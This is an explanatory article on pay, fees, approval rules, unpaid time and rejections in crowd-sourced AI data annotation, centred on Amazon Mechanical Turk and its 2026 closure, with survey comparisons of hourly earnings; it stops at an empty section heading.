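# Pay, Payout and Working Conditions in Crowd-Sourced AI Data Annotation

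## How does microtask annotation work, and how is a task paid?

Data annotation is the human work of labelling, rating, transcribing or writing the material that engineers use to train and test AI systems. A program that recognises street signs learns from photographs in which people have marked the signs. A chatbot improves when people compare two of its answers and pick the better one. Companies buy much of this work through websites that divide it into microtasks, which usually take seconds or minutes each. Workers do these on their own computers for a fixed price per task.

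The best known of these sites was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human chess master hidden in its cabinet. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence." A program sent out a question it could not answer, and a person answered it for a few cents.

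### One image task, from posting to payment

On Mechanical Turk, a microtask was called a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT, and the client who posted it was called a requester. Requesters split large jobs into many HITs. *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a project to sort 10,000 images, which becomes 10,000 HITs that hundreds of workers can do at the same time. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, ran the site.

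AWS's *HIT*, a reference page for programmers, gives an example of one such task, in which the worker selects the image that best represents a description. The requester offers $0.25, allows five minutes, wants answers from five different workers, and has one day to review each answer. Only workers who score above 18 on a particular qualification may take part. Twenty-five cents was good pay on the site, where most tasks paid a few cents and the minimum was one cent.

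The requester alone chose these numbers. AWS's *HIT attributes* advised requesters to set a time limit that would let a worker finish despite difficulties, but warned that a very long limit could put workers off if it seemed out of proportion to the reward. The limit was only a maximum, so workers could not learn much from it about how long the task would take. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, most requesters then bought enough credit in advance to cover all the rewards and fees, though Amazon let some pay later by invoice.

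A worker who signed in saw a list of HITs and clicked "Accept & Work". That created an "assignment", one worker's attempt at one HIT, and started a timer. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* for workers described three possible outcomes. If the timer's five minutes ran out, the site offered the task to somebody else. A worker who found the task too hard could return it without any effect on their rating. A worker who submitted an answer got another similar HIT and waited for the requester to approve or reject the first.

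AWS told programmers that when a requester approved a task, the worker received the reward and Amazon received the fee. If the requester did nothing, the site approved the work automatically at the end of the review period. This period was one day in the specimen and could be as long as 30 days. AWS urged requesters to keep it short because workers were waiting for their money. If a requester set it to zero, all work was approved on arrival.

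If a requester rejected a worker's answer, the worker was not paid. The Participation Agreement allowed rejection only for "good cause", but in the same document Amazon called its site a venue and declined responsibility for settling disputes between workers and requesters. A worker who thought a rejection unfair could write to the requester, who had 30 days from submission to reverse it. Amazon admitted that some requesters did not read their messages every day. The requester owned the answer as soon as the worker did the task, whether or not the requester paid for it.

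Amazon's fee came on top of the reward, so the worker in the example received the full 25 cents. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's price list, the basic fee was 20% of the reward and any bonus, with a minimum of one cent per answer. Requesters paid another 20% for a HIT that went to ten or more workers. They could also pay up to a dollar more per answer to reach workers with particular characteristics, such as age, sex or occupation.

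| What the requester orders | Workers receive | Amazon receives | Fee as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image, 5 workers at $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.25 | 20% |
| One image, 10 workers at $0.25 | $2.50 | $1.00 | 40% |
| One image, 5 workers at $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 | 100% |
| One survey, 300 women at $1.00 | $300 | $270 | 90% |

At the specimen's price, a set of 10,000 images with five answers each would have cost $15,000, of which $12,500 went to workers. The one-cent minimum fee had the most effect on the lowest-paid tasks. For any reward below five cents the fee was more than 20%, and on a one-cent task Amazon earned as much as the worker did. The surcharge for ten or more workers mattered less for annotation, since a project collecting three or five answers per image did not incur it. SPSP (2015), a society of social psychologists, reported that when Amazon introduced the surcharge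 in June 2015, it told requesters that HITs with ten or more workers made up less than 0.3% of the total and were mostly surveys and market research.

### Approval rates and qualifications

A rejection also counted against the worker's approval rate, and through it could close off later work. Requesters could restrict any HIT to workers with certain "qualifications", meaning attributes that the site or a requester had attached to an account. Country was one. The two that shaped a worker's prospects most were the number of HITs that requesters had approved and the approval rate. AWS's *QualificationRequirement* defines the rate over everything the worker has submitted:

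approval rate = assignments approved ÷ assignments submitted

AWS's *Selecting eligible workers* gives a conflicting definition that counts only work done for the requester who is hiring. The first definition looks more reliable, since Amazon listed the rate among the values it calculated from marketplace data.

The second guide uses an approval-rate threshold of 95% as its example. At that level, a worker needs nineteen approvals to offset each rejection. Someone with 94 approvals and 6 rejections does not qualify, and needs 20 more approvals in a row to qualify again. One rejection would move the rate by several points for a worker with few submissions, so Amazon displayed the rate as 100% until a worker had submitted 100 assignments.

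This protected beginners from bad luck, but it also meant that a complete novice passed a 95% filter. Amazon therefore suggested that requesters also require a minimum number of approved HITs. Its website offered minimums from 50 to 10,000, and its blog gave 5,000 or 10,000 when it mentioned the filter. Beginners therefore had to build up a record on whatever tasks were open to them. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimated that workers spent about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks before they qualified for better ones. This is a rough estimate, based on workers' discussions and advice given to researchers rather than on logged hours.

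The highest tier of workers was the "Masters", whom Amazon selected using statistical models of past performance. Workers could not apply for the status, and Amazon could revoke it. Requesters who wanted Masters paid Amazon an extra 5% of the reward, but a Master earned more only if the requester chose to offer more. Requesters could also hide a HIT from workers who did not qualify, so two workers on the site at the same time might see quite different HITs.

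### Marketplaces, managed platforms and vendors

Mechanical Turk was a marketplace platform, where many requesters posted tasks at prices they set themselves and workers chose which tasks to do. Much annotation for AI now runs on managed platforms, where one company recruits the workers, sets the rates and assigns people to its clients' projects. Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, runs two such platforms, Remotasks and Outlier. DataAnnotation, which belongs to Scale's competitor Surge AI, works in a similar way, and so does Mercor, which recruits people with professional training for AI companies.

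On a managed platform, the worker may never learn who the client is. The company running the platform sets the rate, judges the work and controls the account. On Mechanical Turk, these powers were split between the requester and Amazon, and a worker who disliked one requester's prices could at least move on to another.

Other companies supply workers for tasks on another company's system. Clickworker, a German crowd-work company, gives its members access to the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), Microsoft's system for microtasks such as judging search results. Workers do the tasks on UHRS, but Clickworker pays them. If there is a problem with their pay, it may not be obvious which company can explain it.

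### Who did the work, and how many

Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, a figure that dates from January 2011 and counts all registered accounts, including unused ones. Counts of active workers are far lower. More than 100,000 workers were available on the site, but only about 2,000 were working at any one time, according to a 2018 estimate. In 2019, between 15,000 and 30,000 people in the United States completed at least one HIT each month, and about 4,500 newcomers joined each month. Unless the workforce was growing fast, thousands must also have been leaving every month.

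Nobody outside Amazon knows how many workers remained at the end. Amazon gave no number of active workers when it announced the closure, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, wrote of hundreds of thousands of people losing the platform and its income. That figure is plausible if it counts registered accounts, but hard to reconcile with the monthly counts if it means people who were still earning.

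Most workers lived in the United States: about 80% in 2015, 60% in 2019 and 90% in early 2023. India was a distant second. Most workers did HITs as a sideline. In research by CloudResearch, a firm that recruits survey participants, only about 7% treated them much like a full-time job, and the typical worker in 2019 spent five to eight hours a week on them.

The minority who depended on the site often had few alternatives. Krystal Kauffman started there in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and says its workers included single parents, carers and people with disabilities. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, started in 2008 while on maternity leave. She went full time in 2012, after losing her job, so she could look after a son with special needs.

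### From launch to closure

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to help label data in its own online store, then opened it to outside customers. Machine-learning researchers began using it because it was cheap and fast. Its workers helped produce SQuAD, a widely used set of questions for testing how well programs understand a text, and the Allen Institute for AI used it to collect examples of common-sense knowledge. In 2018 AWS began to promote Mechanical Turk as a source of annotation for SageMaker, its toolkit for building AI models. Customers could then send out labelling jobs from within SageMaker.

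On 30 June 2026, AWS listed Mechanical Turk as closing to new customers on 30 July, according to Classmethod (2026), which published the list. AWS confirmed this in early July, saying it had decided after "careful consideration" and planned no new features, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Will Stop Accepting New Customers For Mechanical Turk* (2026). AWS told existing users in a banner on the site that the change would not affect them.

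That assurance lasted less than four weeks beyond the July date. On 25 August, Amazon announced that it would close the whole service on 30 September. Kauffman reports that only a fraction of users saw the notice on their screens, that most of the workers she met heard the news from one another, and that Amazon's email followed two days later. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure, requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work. After that, the site would approve the rest, though workers would still have to withdraw their final earnings.

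Amazon attributed the shutdown to "an assessment" of its programs but did not say what it had found, so fuller explanations come from outside the company. Pawloski told CNBC that the site had been in decline for years, as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to newer rivals. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) added that AI systems had taken over some of the simple tasks Mechanical Turk used to send to people.

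Several outlets also mentioned that workers were using AI to do the tasks, which spoils data that customers buy as human judgement. They quoted a figure of up to 46% of workers, but that is the top of the range in one 2023 study and is weak evidence about the site as a whole. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) suggested in July that Amazon no longer needed the site because it had a newer labelling service, SageMaker Ground Truth. That explanation has not held up, because Ground Truth closed to new customers on the same day and part of its workforce had been Mechanical Turk's own.

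The June list gave the same date for Mechanical Turk, Ground Truth and a range of other SageMaker tools, many of which had nothing to do with crowd work. Amazon may simply have been clearing out products that no longer covered their costs. The decline Pawloski describes would explain why Mechanical Turk was among them, though without figures from Amazon nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

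The Next Web reports that the market for human annotation has grown, with Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, a site that began by recruiting people for academic studies, all signing up workers to train models. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), AI laboratories now tend to use specialised suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which provide vetted experts who can handle difficult cases. Workers who had only sorted photographs for a few cents each might not be accepted. Amazon did not name a replacement for its customers, and the insurance and travel companies that still relied on Mechanical Turk had about five weeks to find one.

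## How much do workers earn per hour?

Someone paid by the task knows the price of each task but has to work out what an hour brings in. The measure that matters is the effective hourly wage:

effective hourly wage = money received ÷ all time spent, including unpaid time

Suppose a worker spends 90 minutes labeling 200 images at $0.05 each. Before rejections and search time, the worker earns $10, or $6.67 an hour. But the requester rejects 5% of the labels, which reduces the pay to $9.50, and the worker also spent 30 minutes searching for the job. The effective wage is $9.50 for two hours, or $4.75 an hour. Most of the loss comes from the searching, since the rejections alone would have reduced the wage to $6.33 an hour.

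Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on this kind of work and found that low pay and uncounted time were recurring themes. How low pay was on Mechanical Turk has been disputed for a decade, and much of the dispute is about which earnings and which hours to count in the hourly rate.

### What the logs recorded

The most commonly quoted figure is about $2 an hour. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) calculated it in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, using records from a browser plugin that workers chose to install to see what tasks paid per hour. For each task, the plugin recorded the reward, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted or returned it. It recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017.

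Even with exact timestamps, working time was hard to define. Many workers accepted several tasks at once, to keep others from taking them, and did them one by one. Adding up the time from acceptance to submission therefore counts some minutes more than once, and it leaves out the gaps between tasks. Hara and colleagues calculated each worker's hourly wage in three ways. Simple addition gave a median of $1.77. Counting overlapping time only once raised it to $2.11, and also including gaps of less than a minute lowered it to $1.99. The means ranged from $3.13 to $3.48.

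By the simplest method, only 111 workers (4%) averaged more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Few of them were experienced professionals. Half had done 12 tasks or fewer, so one or two well-paid tasks could have raised their average above $7.25.

Yet the average requester in the same records paid $11.58 an hour. Both findings can be true because some requesters posted far more work than others. Suppose nine requesters each post one task paying $12 an hour, and a tenth posts 991 tasks paying $2 an hour. The average requester pays $11 an hour, but the average task pays $2.09, and workers will spend nearly all their time on the $2 tasks. In the plugin's records, 3,667 requesters appeared with a single task each, while one requester accounted for 405,709 tasks. A few very high payers also pulled up the average; the median requester paid $4.57 an hour. The average and median for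 requesters both leave out tasks that workers returned unfinished.

Much of the low-paid, high-volume work was transcription. Median pay was $1.24 an hour for some 314,000 data-transcription tasks and $1.13 for 152,000 image-transcription tasks. Video evaluation, also a form of annotation, had a median of $10.30 an hour across about 50,000 tasks. Tasks with higher prices also tended to pay more per hour. Hara and colleagues' fitted line predicts $2.06 an hour for a one-cent task and $8.84 for a one-dollar task, although price explained less than a fifth of the variation.

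### What workers reported

Workers in the United States have generally reported higher hourly earnings than those calculated from the logs. For *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work*, Berg et al. (2018) surveyed workers on five platforms in 2017 on behalf of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. They asked workers how much they earned in a typical week, how many hours they spent on paid tasks, and how many they spent on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks, taking qualification tests and doing work that requesters rejected.

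About 2,000 workers gave usable answers. On average they earned $4.43 per hour of paid work, or $3.31 when Berg et al. included unpaid hours. The median fell from $3.00 to $2.16. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) summarised the unpaid work as 20 minutes in every hour. The averages suggest slightly less, about 20 unpaid minutes for each hour of paid work, since $4.43 for 80 minutes comes to $3.32 an hour.

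| Platform, 2017 | Mean, paid hours only | Mean, all hours | Median, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, US workers | $8.51 | $6.54 | $5.63 |
| Prolific | $5.45 | $4.26 | $3.56 |
| Clickworker | $4.49 | $3.19 | $2.13 |
| Mechanical Turk, Indian workers | $3.40 | $2.53 | $1.67 |
| Microworkers | $3.00 | $2.15 | $1.01 |
| CrowdFlower | $2.65 | $1.95 | $1.11 |

Americans on Mechanical Turk earned the most per hour, but 64% of them still earned less than the federal minimum wage, counting unpaid time. Their average was about two and a half times that of Indian workers on the same site. But a dollar buys more in India, and after adjusting for this, Berg et al. found that Indian workers earned 1.3 times as much as Americans on average.

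An American survey from the year before points to somewhat lower pay. The Pew Research Center posted its questionnaire as a task on Mechanical Turk in February 2016, and 2,884 US workers answered questions about their habits and earnings. *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* reports that 52% said they typically earned less than $5 an hour, and only 8% said $8 or more. People who relied on the site for most of their income earned little more per hour than those who used it as a sideline. Pew relied on workers' own reports of their hourly pay because Amazon showed them their earnings but not their total working time. The result is close to that of an earlier round of the ILO survey, in which the median American on the site made $4.66 an hour in 2015, including unpaid time.

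The most favourable account is *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* by Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), all of whom had ties to CloudResearch, a company whose business includes helping researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. They listed about 43,000 people who had done at least one task in October or November 2019, grouped them by experience, and invited a random sample from each group. This was a better way to sample than accepting the first people to answer a posted survey, because the busiest workers tend to answer first. They surveyed 2,026 US workers in December 2019 and 2,068 in March 2020.

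When Moss and colleagues asked how much people *can* earn on the site, the mean answer was $10.41 an hour and the median $6.48. They also examined more than 26 million completed tasks in CloudResearch's database, where the mean hourly wage rose from $5.48 in late 2015 to $6.85 at the end of 2019.

Their respondents had few complaints about how requesters treated them. On average, they said that 85% of requesters had been fair and honest, compared with 74% of employers elsewhere, and 90% were satisfied with the amount of stress. But 65% felt underpaid, compared with 43% of Americans in a Gallup poll, while about 60% said they were satisfied with what they made. Both can be true because 56% thought of the site as paid leisure, and people may accept a rate for a pastime that they would refuse for a job. The sampling list also contained only people who were still doing tasks, so the survey missed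 anyone who had quit over the pay.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | Whose work | How the study measured pay | Median per hour | Mean per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | Plugin users, countries unknown, 2014–17 | Logged time, including abandoned tasks | $1.77–2.11 | $3.13–3.48 |
| Pew Research Center | US workers, 2016 | Workers' own estimates | Under $5 | Not given |
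| Berg et al. | US workers, 2017 | Recalled pay and hours, including unpaid time | $5.63 | $6.54 |
| Moss and colleagues, survey | US workers, 2019 | What people "can" earn | $6.48 | $10.41 |
| Moss and colleagues, task records | CloudResearch tasks, 2015–19 | Time from start to finish of each task | Not given | $5.48–6.85 |

Some of the gap comes from how hourly pay is averaged. If one $0.50 task takes a minute and another takes 29 minutes, the first pays $30 an hour and the second about $1.03, so the average task pays about $15.50 an hour. But a worker who does both earns $1 in half an hour, or $2 an hour. Averaging over tasks gives both the same weight, even though the slow one takes up far more of the worker's time.

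In the plugin's records, hourly pay depends heavily on how it is averaged. Hara and colleagues' mean across tasks was $5.66 an hour, very close to the $5.48 that Moss and colleagues found for late 2015, so the two sets of records may hardly disagree on this measure. But the average plugin user earned $95.96 in 54 hours of logged time, or $1.78 an hour.

Moss and colleagues defend the mean with the example of a worker who does nine $1 tasks and one $20 task. The median is $1 per task, which ignores most of the money, while the mean of $2.90 includes it. This is a fair objection to a median across tasks, but not to the $1.77 figure, which is a median across workers. Hara and colleagues divided each worker's total pay, including pay from any well-paid tasks, by their total time. They also write that the median rises to $3.18 if one ignores unpaid work, but that number is a median over tasks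 and clusters of overlapping tasks, so it is not comparable with the $1.77.

Hourly pay estimates can be too low or too high, depending on which unpaid time they count. Nearly a third of the hours the plugin recorded were on tasks that workers accepted and then returned. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds but the mean was more than six minutes, which suggests that people left some tasks open for hours while doing something else. Counting all of that time as work probably understates pay, but excluding it still puts the average plugin user's pay at only about $2.60 an hour. Hara and colleagues were conservative in counting search time, leaving out any gap of more than a minute. The CloudResearch calculation covered only the time from the start of each task to its end, so it excluded searching.

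Memory probably accounts for some of the rest. A worker asked about a typical week may picture a good one, or forget the tasks they gave up on. Workers on Mechanical Turk could easily look up their pay per task but not their hours, so an error in the hours could make the estimated hourly wage quite wrong without their noticing. The size and direction of that error are unknown.

Where the workers lived also matters. Pew and CloudResearch surveyed only Americans, while the plugin did not record its users' locations. The ILO's median for Indian workers, $1.67, is close to Hara and colleagues' figure, so a large Indian share among plugin users would explain much of the gap. But the site had about four American workers for each Indian one in 2017. At that ratio, the ILO's averages for the two countries combine to about $5.75 an hour. Location can explain the whole gap only if the mix of countries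 among plugin users was very different from that of the site's other workers.

The kind of work may matter more, particularly for annotation. CloudResearch's customers mostly run studies, so its database is weak evidence about pay for bulk labelling or transcription. In Hara and colleagues' data, surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.26 for the category that included transcription and photo tagging. Someone who mainly answered surveys and someone who mainly transcribed receipts could therefore have given different but accurate accounts of pay on the site.

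CloudResearch had a commercial interest in the answer, because its customers might have left Mechanical Turk if they thought it exploited workers. Moss and colleagues disclosed this and published their data. They also said that asking what people "can" earn might push the answers up, and offered the task records as a check. But asking about potential earnings, using task averages and leaving out time spent searching for tasks all tend to raise the figure. Their sampling was careful, and their findings about how workers felt seem more reliable than those about wages.

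An American who mixed surveys with other tasks probably earned around $5 or $6 an hour in the late 2010s. People who did bulk transcription, or who worked from poorer countries, probably earned closer to $2. Experience probably helped too. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published by In These Times, Turkopticon organiser Krista Pawloski recalls that she took low-paid jobs at first and became choosier once she relied on the site full time. These figures are now historical, but they still circulate. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, US legislators cited the $1.77 median in a letter about the treatment of data workers.

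### Pay in 2025 and 2026

Recent US surveys cover a different workforce, one that earns more per hour and often has an actual employer. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a union of Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, released that September, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

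| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

These self-reported hourly rates are not effective wages, which would also account for unpaid time. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone working the median hours at the median wage of $15, three unpaid hours of waiting a week would reduce effective pay to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.75. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay. Of these, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period, though people who suspect they are underpaid are presumably the most likely to calculate it.

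The sample is small and probably leans towards dissatisfied workers. The organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks. They told respondents in the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support efforts "to build worker power". Some percentages are also inconsistent, such as the share of contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another. Most respondents worked for vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic, which supply raters to Google and other technology companies, so the $15 median describes outsourced employment better than work on a marketplace like Mechanical Turk.

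In 2019 Google announced that it would require its vendors to pay at least $15 an hour plus health benefits, but it dropped the requirement in 2024, according to a search rater writing in Fortune (2024). Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, told the union's researchers that he made $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. Staffing agencies can take a further share. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic raters hired through agencies made about two-thirds of what their coworkers did.

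Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website, draws on a survey of better-placed workers. Of its US respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had other professional or academic activities. In the union's survey, 45% had no job besides their data work and a quarter relied on public assistance. The samples differ in the way one might expect given the organisations behind them, and nobody has a full list of annotators from which to draw a neutral sample. Both surveys cover only the United States. Pay can be far lower elsewhere, and a survey of workers in Egypt found pay of $1.22 an hour.

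### Advertised rates and received pay

Advertised rates for AI training work are much higher. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding work. AITraining.jobs is a job board that earns commission on some of its referrals, so it gains when people sign up.

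Rates vary widely between platforms, even for similar work. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform typically offers US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work. The widest gap is in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners advertised $24.

The median of $50 across advertisements is not a typical worker's wage, and neither was the $11.58 on Mechanical Turk. An advertisement for two cardiologists may count as much as one for 2,000 image labellers. Many of the rates are for specialists, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce at this level that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. An hourly rate also doesn't show how much work there will be. Five hours a week at $50 brings in $250, while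 the median worker in the union's survey made $435 a week at $15.

Workers can also receive less than the advertised rate for the hours they do get. In 2017, Clickworker advertised average earnings of $9 an hour, but its workers in the ILO survey reported an average of about $4.50 per hour of paid work. Only 7% made $9 or more once Berg et al. included unpaid time. Today's managed platforms seem to have no public equivalent of that comparison or of the plugin's logs, so the evidence is mostly individual accounts.

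Several of those accounts concern time limits. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects a task expired after its maximum time, often an hour or two, and the worker got nothing. Some tasks required the worker to keep writing prompts until an AI model failed, which might not happen before the time ran out. A Telus worker said that a task with a five-minute allowance paid for five minutes however long it took, so a rater on $14 an hour who needs ten minutes to check a video properly effectively earns $7 an hour.

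## Which work goes unpaid?

Running out of time, as the Outlier worker described, is one of several ways workers can go unpaid. Platforms that pay by the task pay only for finished work that the client accepts, and workers put in a lot of effort before that point.

### Before and between tasks

A worker first has to find tasks. On Mechanical Turk this meant searching the list of HITs, previewing promising ones and checking good requesters' pages for new ones. Some requesters also set a qualification test, which was usually unpaid. Hara and colleagues, whose plugin logs produced the estimate of about $2 an hour, recorded some 23,000 tasks with a reward of $0. These were typically qualification tasks such as profile questionnaires.

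Reading instructions also takes time, and whether that time is worth spending depends on how many tasks the worker can then do. Ten minutes of reading adds three seconds to each label if the worker does 200, but 30 seconds if other workers finish the batch when the worker has done only 20.

Some requesters put screening questions at the start of a task and turn away workers who score too low. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* gives the example of requiring at least 70% on three questions, and counts screened-out workers' time as unpaid labour.

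Workers also give up on tasks they have begun, because the page breaks, the job is longer than it looked or the instructions make no sense. The returned tasks that took up so much time in Hara and colleagues' logs were only 12.8% of the total, and the logs do not show why workers returned them. Even a careful requester can cause many returns. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* describes an experiment in which workers were offered 60 cents to mark every mention of two people or things in a short document. 216 people finished the task, while 657 opened and returned it, some after marking part of the text. An easier task in the same study, rating the sentiment of ten examples, had 30 returns and 224 completions.

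On managed platforms, unpaid work can also include training. A worker may have to study a client's guidelines and pass an assessment before doing any paid work on a project, and repeat this for the next one. Workers in the United States have sued over unpaid training. Researchers have timed unpaid work on Mechanical Turk, but nobody seems to have timed this training in the same way.

### How much time it takes

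The most detailed timings come from *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021), which tracked 100 workers for a week. The researchers built a browser plugin that detected which Mechanical Turk page a worker had open. They counted time on a requester's profile as watching for work, for example, and time on the message form as contacting a requester. The plugin recorded time only while the page was in front and the worker was typing, scrolling or moving the mouse. Every 30 seconds it also checked the worker's queue of accepted tasks, because some tasks took place on other websites.

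The 100 workers completed 40,903 tasks. On a median day they spent 67 minutes on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities, or 33% of their time. Including the unpaid time lowered the median hourly wage from $3.76 to $2.83. The hourly wage falls by a third for a worker who spends a third of their time unpaid, but the median fell by only a quarter, presumably because each figure is a separate median across workers.

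| Unpaid activity | Workers who did it | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that ran out of time | 37% | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| Starting tasks, then returning them | 92% | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Checking the dashboard | 97% | 2.8 | 10.6 |
| Sending messages to requesters | 51% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Watching requesters' profiles | 69% | 1.1 | 15.0 |
| Searching the full list of tasks | 96% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
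| Previewing tasks | 66% | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The medians must leave out workers who did not do the activity, since 63% of workers had no expired tasks and the median would otherwise be zero, not 4.5 minutes. The means are much higher because a few people lost a great deal of time. Toxtli and colleagues found that the workers who lost the most to time limits tended to reserve many tasks at once and then run out of time for some of them. The row on expired tasks needs some caution because its published standard deviation is 1.5 minutes, and a mean and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation apart.

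Toxtli and colleagues meant their estimate of unpaid work to be low. They left out breaks and the time between accepting a task and first interacting with it, which they assumed workers spent reading instructions. The plugin tracked only Mechanical Turk pages, so it also missed the hours workers spent on forums and review sites finding out which requesters to trust. This may partly explain why workers guessed they did two hours of unpaid work a day, far more than the plugin recorded. On the other hand, some of the time workers spend checking their dashboards is not labour.

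Toxtli and colleagues studied only a hundred volunteers, and recruited some of them from mailing lists for their earlier studies. But their result is not far from the much larger ILO survey's, in which unpaid work took about a quarter of workers' time.

The 21 workers with Amazon's Masters status spent about 20% of their time unpaid, compared with 43% for everyone else. Masters may have been better at finding work, or may have had access to tasks that other workers did not. Indian workers spent 45% of their time unpaid and Americans 23%, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant.

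### When a requester rejects finished work

A requester who rejected a worker's answer could keep it without paying. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject work only when the worker was clearly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise someone for an honest mistake or unclear instructions. But this was only advice, and according to Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), Amazon had no process for checking whether rejected work was actually bad.

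*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) includes workers' accounts of how their work came to be rejected. One lost the pay for a survey for entering an "old code", although the survey had displayed that code at the end. Another had work rejected for not following the translation part of a task, although the task had none. Others accidentally submitted unfinished answers by pressing the enter key. Requesters had no obligation to reply to workers who asked about a rejection, and often ignored them.

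The 1,092 comments came from 391 American workers whom the researchers had asked to discuss Amazon's participation agreement. Rejection was the subject of 437 comments, but more than two-thirds of those came from two threads specifically about rejected work, so rejection did not necessarily make up 40% of workers' worries. Workers in a later survey, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), were still frustrated by unexplained rejections, and preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high pay that they might not get.

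Workers and requesters also faced different risks. Turkopticon reports that rejections stayed on a worker's record indefinitely. McInnis and colleagues point out that a requester with a bad reputation could delete the account and start again under another name, with the same tools.

### The AI Insights rejections

On 19 August 2022, a requester called AI Insights posted two batches totaling more than 70,000 simple tasks, at one cent each. Work was scarce that week and the requester had a 99% approval rating, so workers took the tasks quickly, and some did hundreds. AI Insights rejected every submission shortly after receiving it.

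Turkopticon's *Newsletter 27* (2023) says several Amazon representatives privately agreed that the rejections were unfair. There had been a coding error in the task, and AI Insights had rejected the work and stopped answering messages. One representative asked whether Turkopticon knew the requester's new name. This is the campaigners' account, but it fits the pattern of the rejections, since it is hard to see how every worker could have failed a one-click task.

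The whole job was worth only about $700 to workers. One worker had joined the site that day. Another, who had lost $1.31, wrote, "I don't care if they keep the money at this point", and asked only for the rejections to be removed from their record.

More than 40 days after their work was rejected, some workers found that rejections had been changed to approvals, although Amazon had always told them this was impossible after 30 days. The changes stopped the same day they began. Turkopticon's *Amazon, we need some answers* reports on 35 affected workers who filled in a form about 3,639 tasks. Four of them had a combined 121 tasks approved, about 3% of the total. Turkopticon could find no pattern in whose rejections were reversed, and it did not know whether Amazon or the requester had reversed them.

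Amazon told workers who asked for help that it could not "get involved in disputes between workers and requesters", according to a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay (2023) co-written by Turkopticon's lead organiser, Krystal Kauffman. Turkopticon kept pressing the company, and at a meeting in March 2023 an Amazon engineer agreed to look into a possible solution. A few weeks later Amazon replied, without giving a reason, that it was "not able to make any retroactive changes". The 30-day limit alone cannot explain the refusal, because somebody had already made such changes after the deadline.

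Turkopticon also petitioned Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker, and suggested ten a day. The worker who lost $1.31 would still have lost the money, but would have had ten rejections on their record instead of 131. But the limit would also have protected someone who submitted hundreds of random answers in a day.

Mass rejections continued. Turkopticon's *Mass rejections are still very real* reports that after a later one, some workers had their rejections reversed, some saw the work disappear from their accounts, and others saw no change.

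### Rare on average

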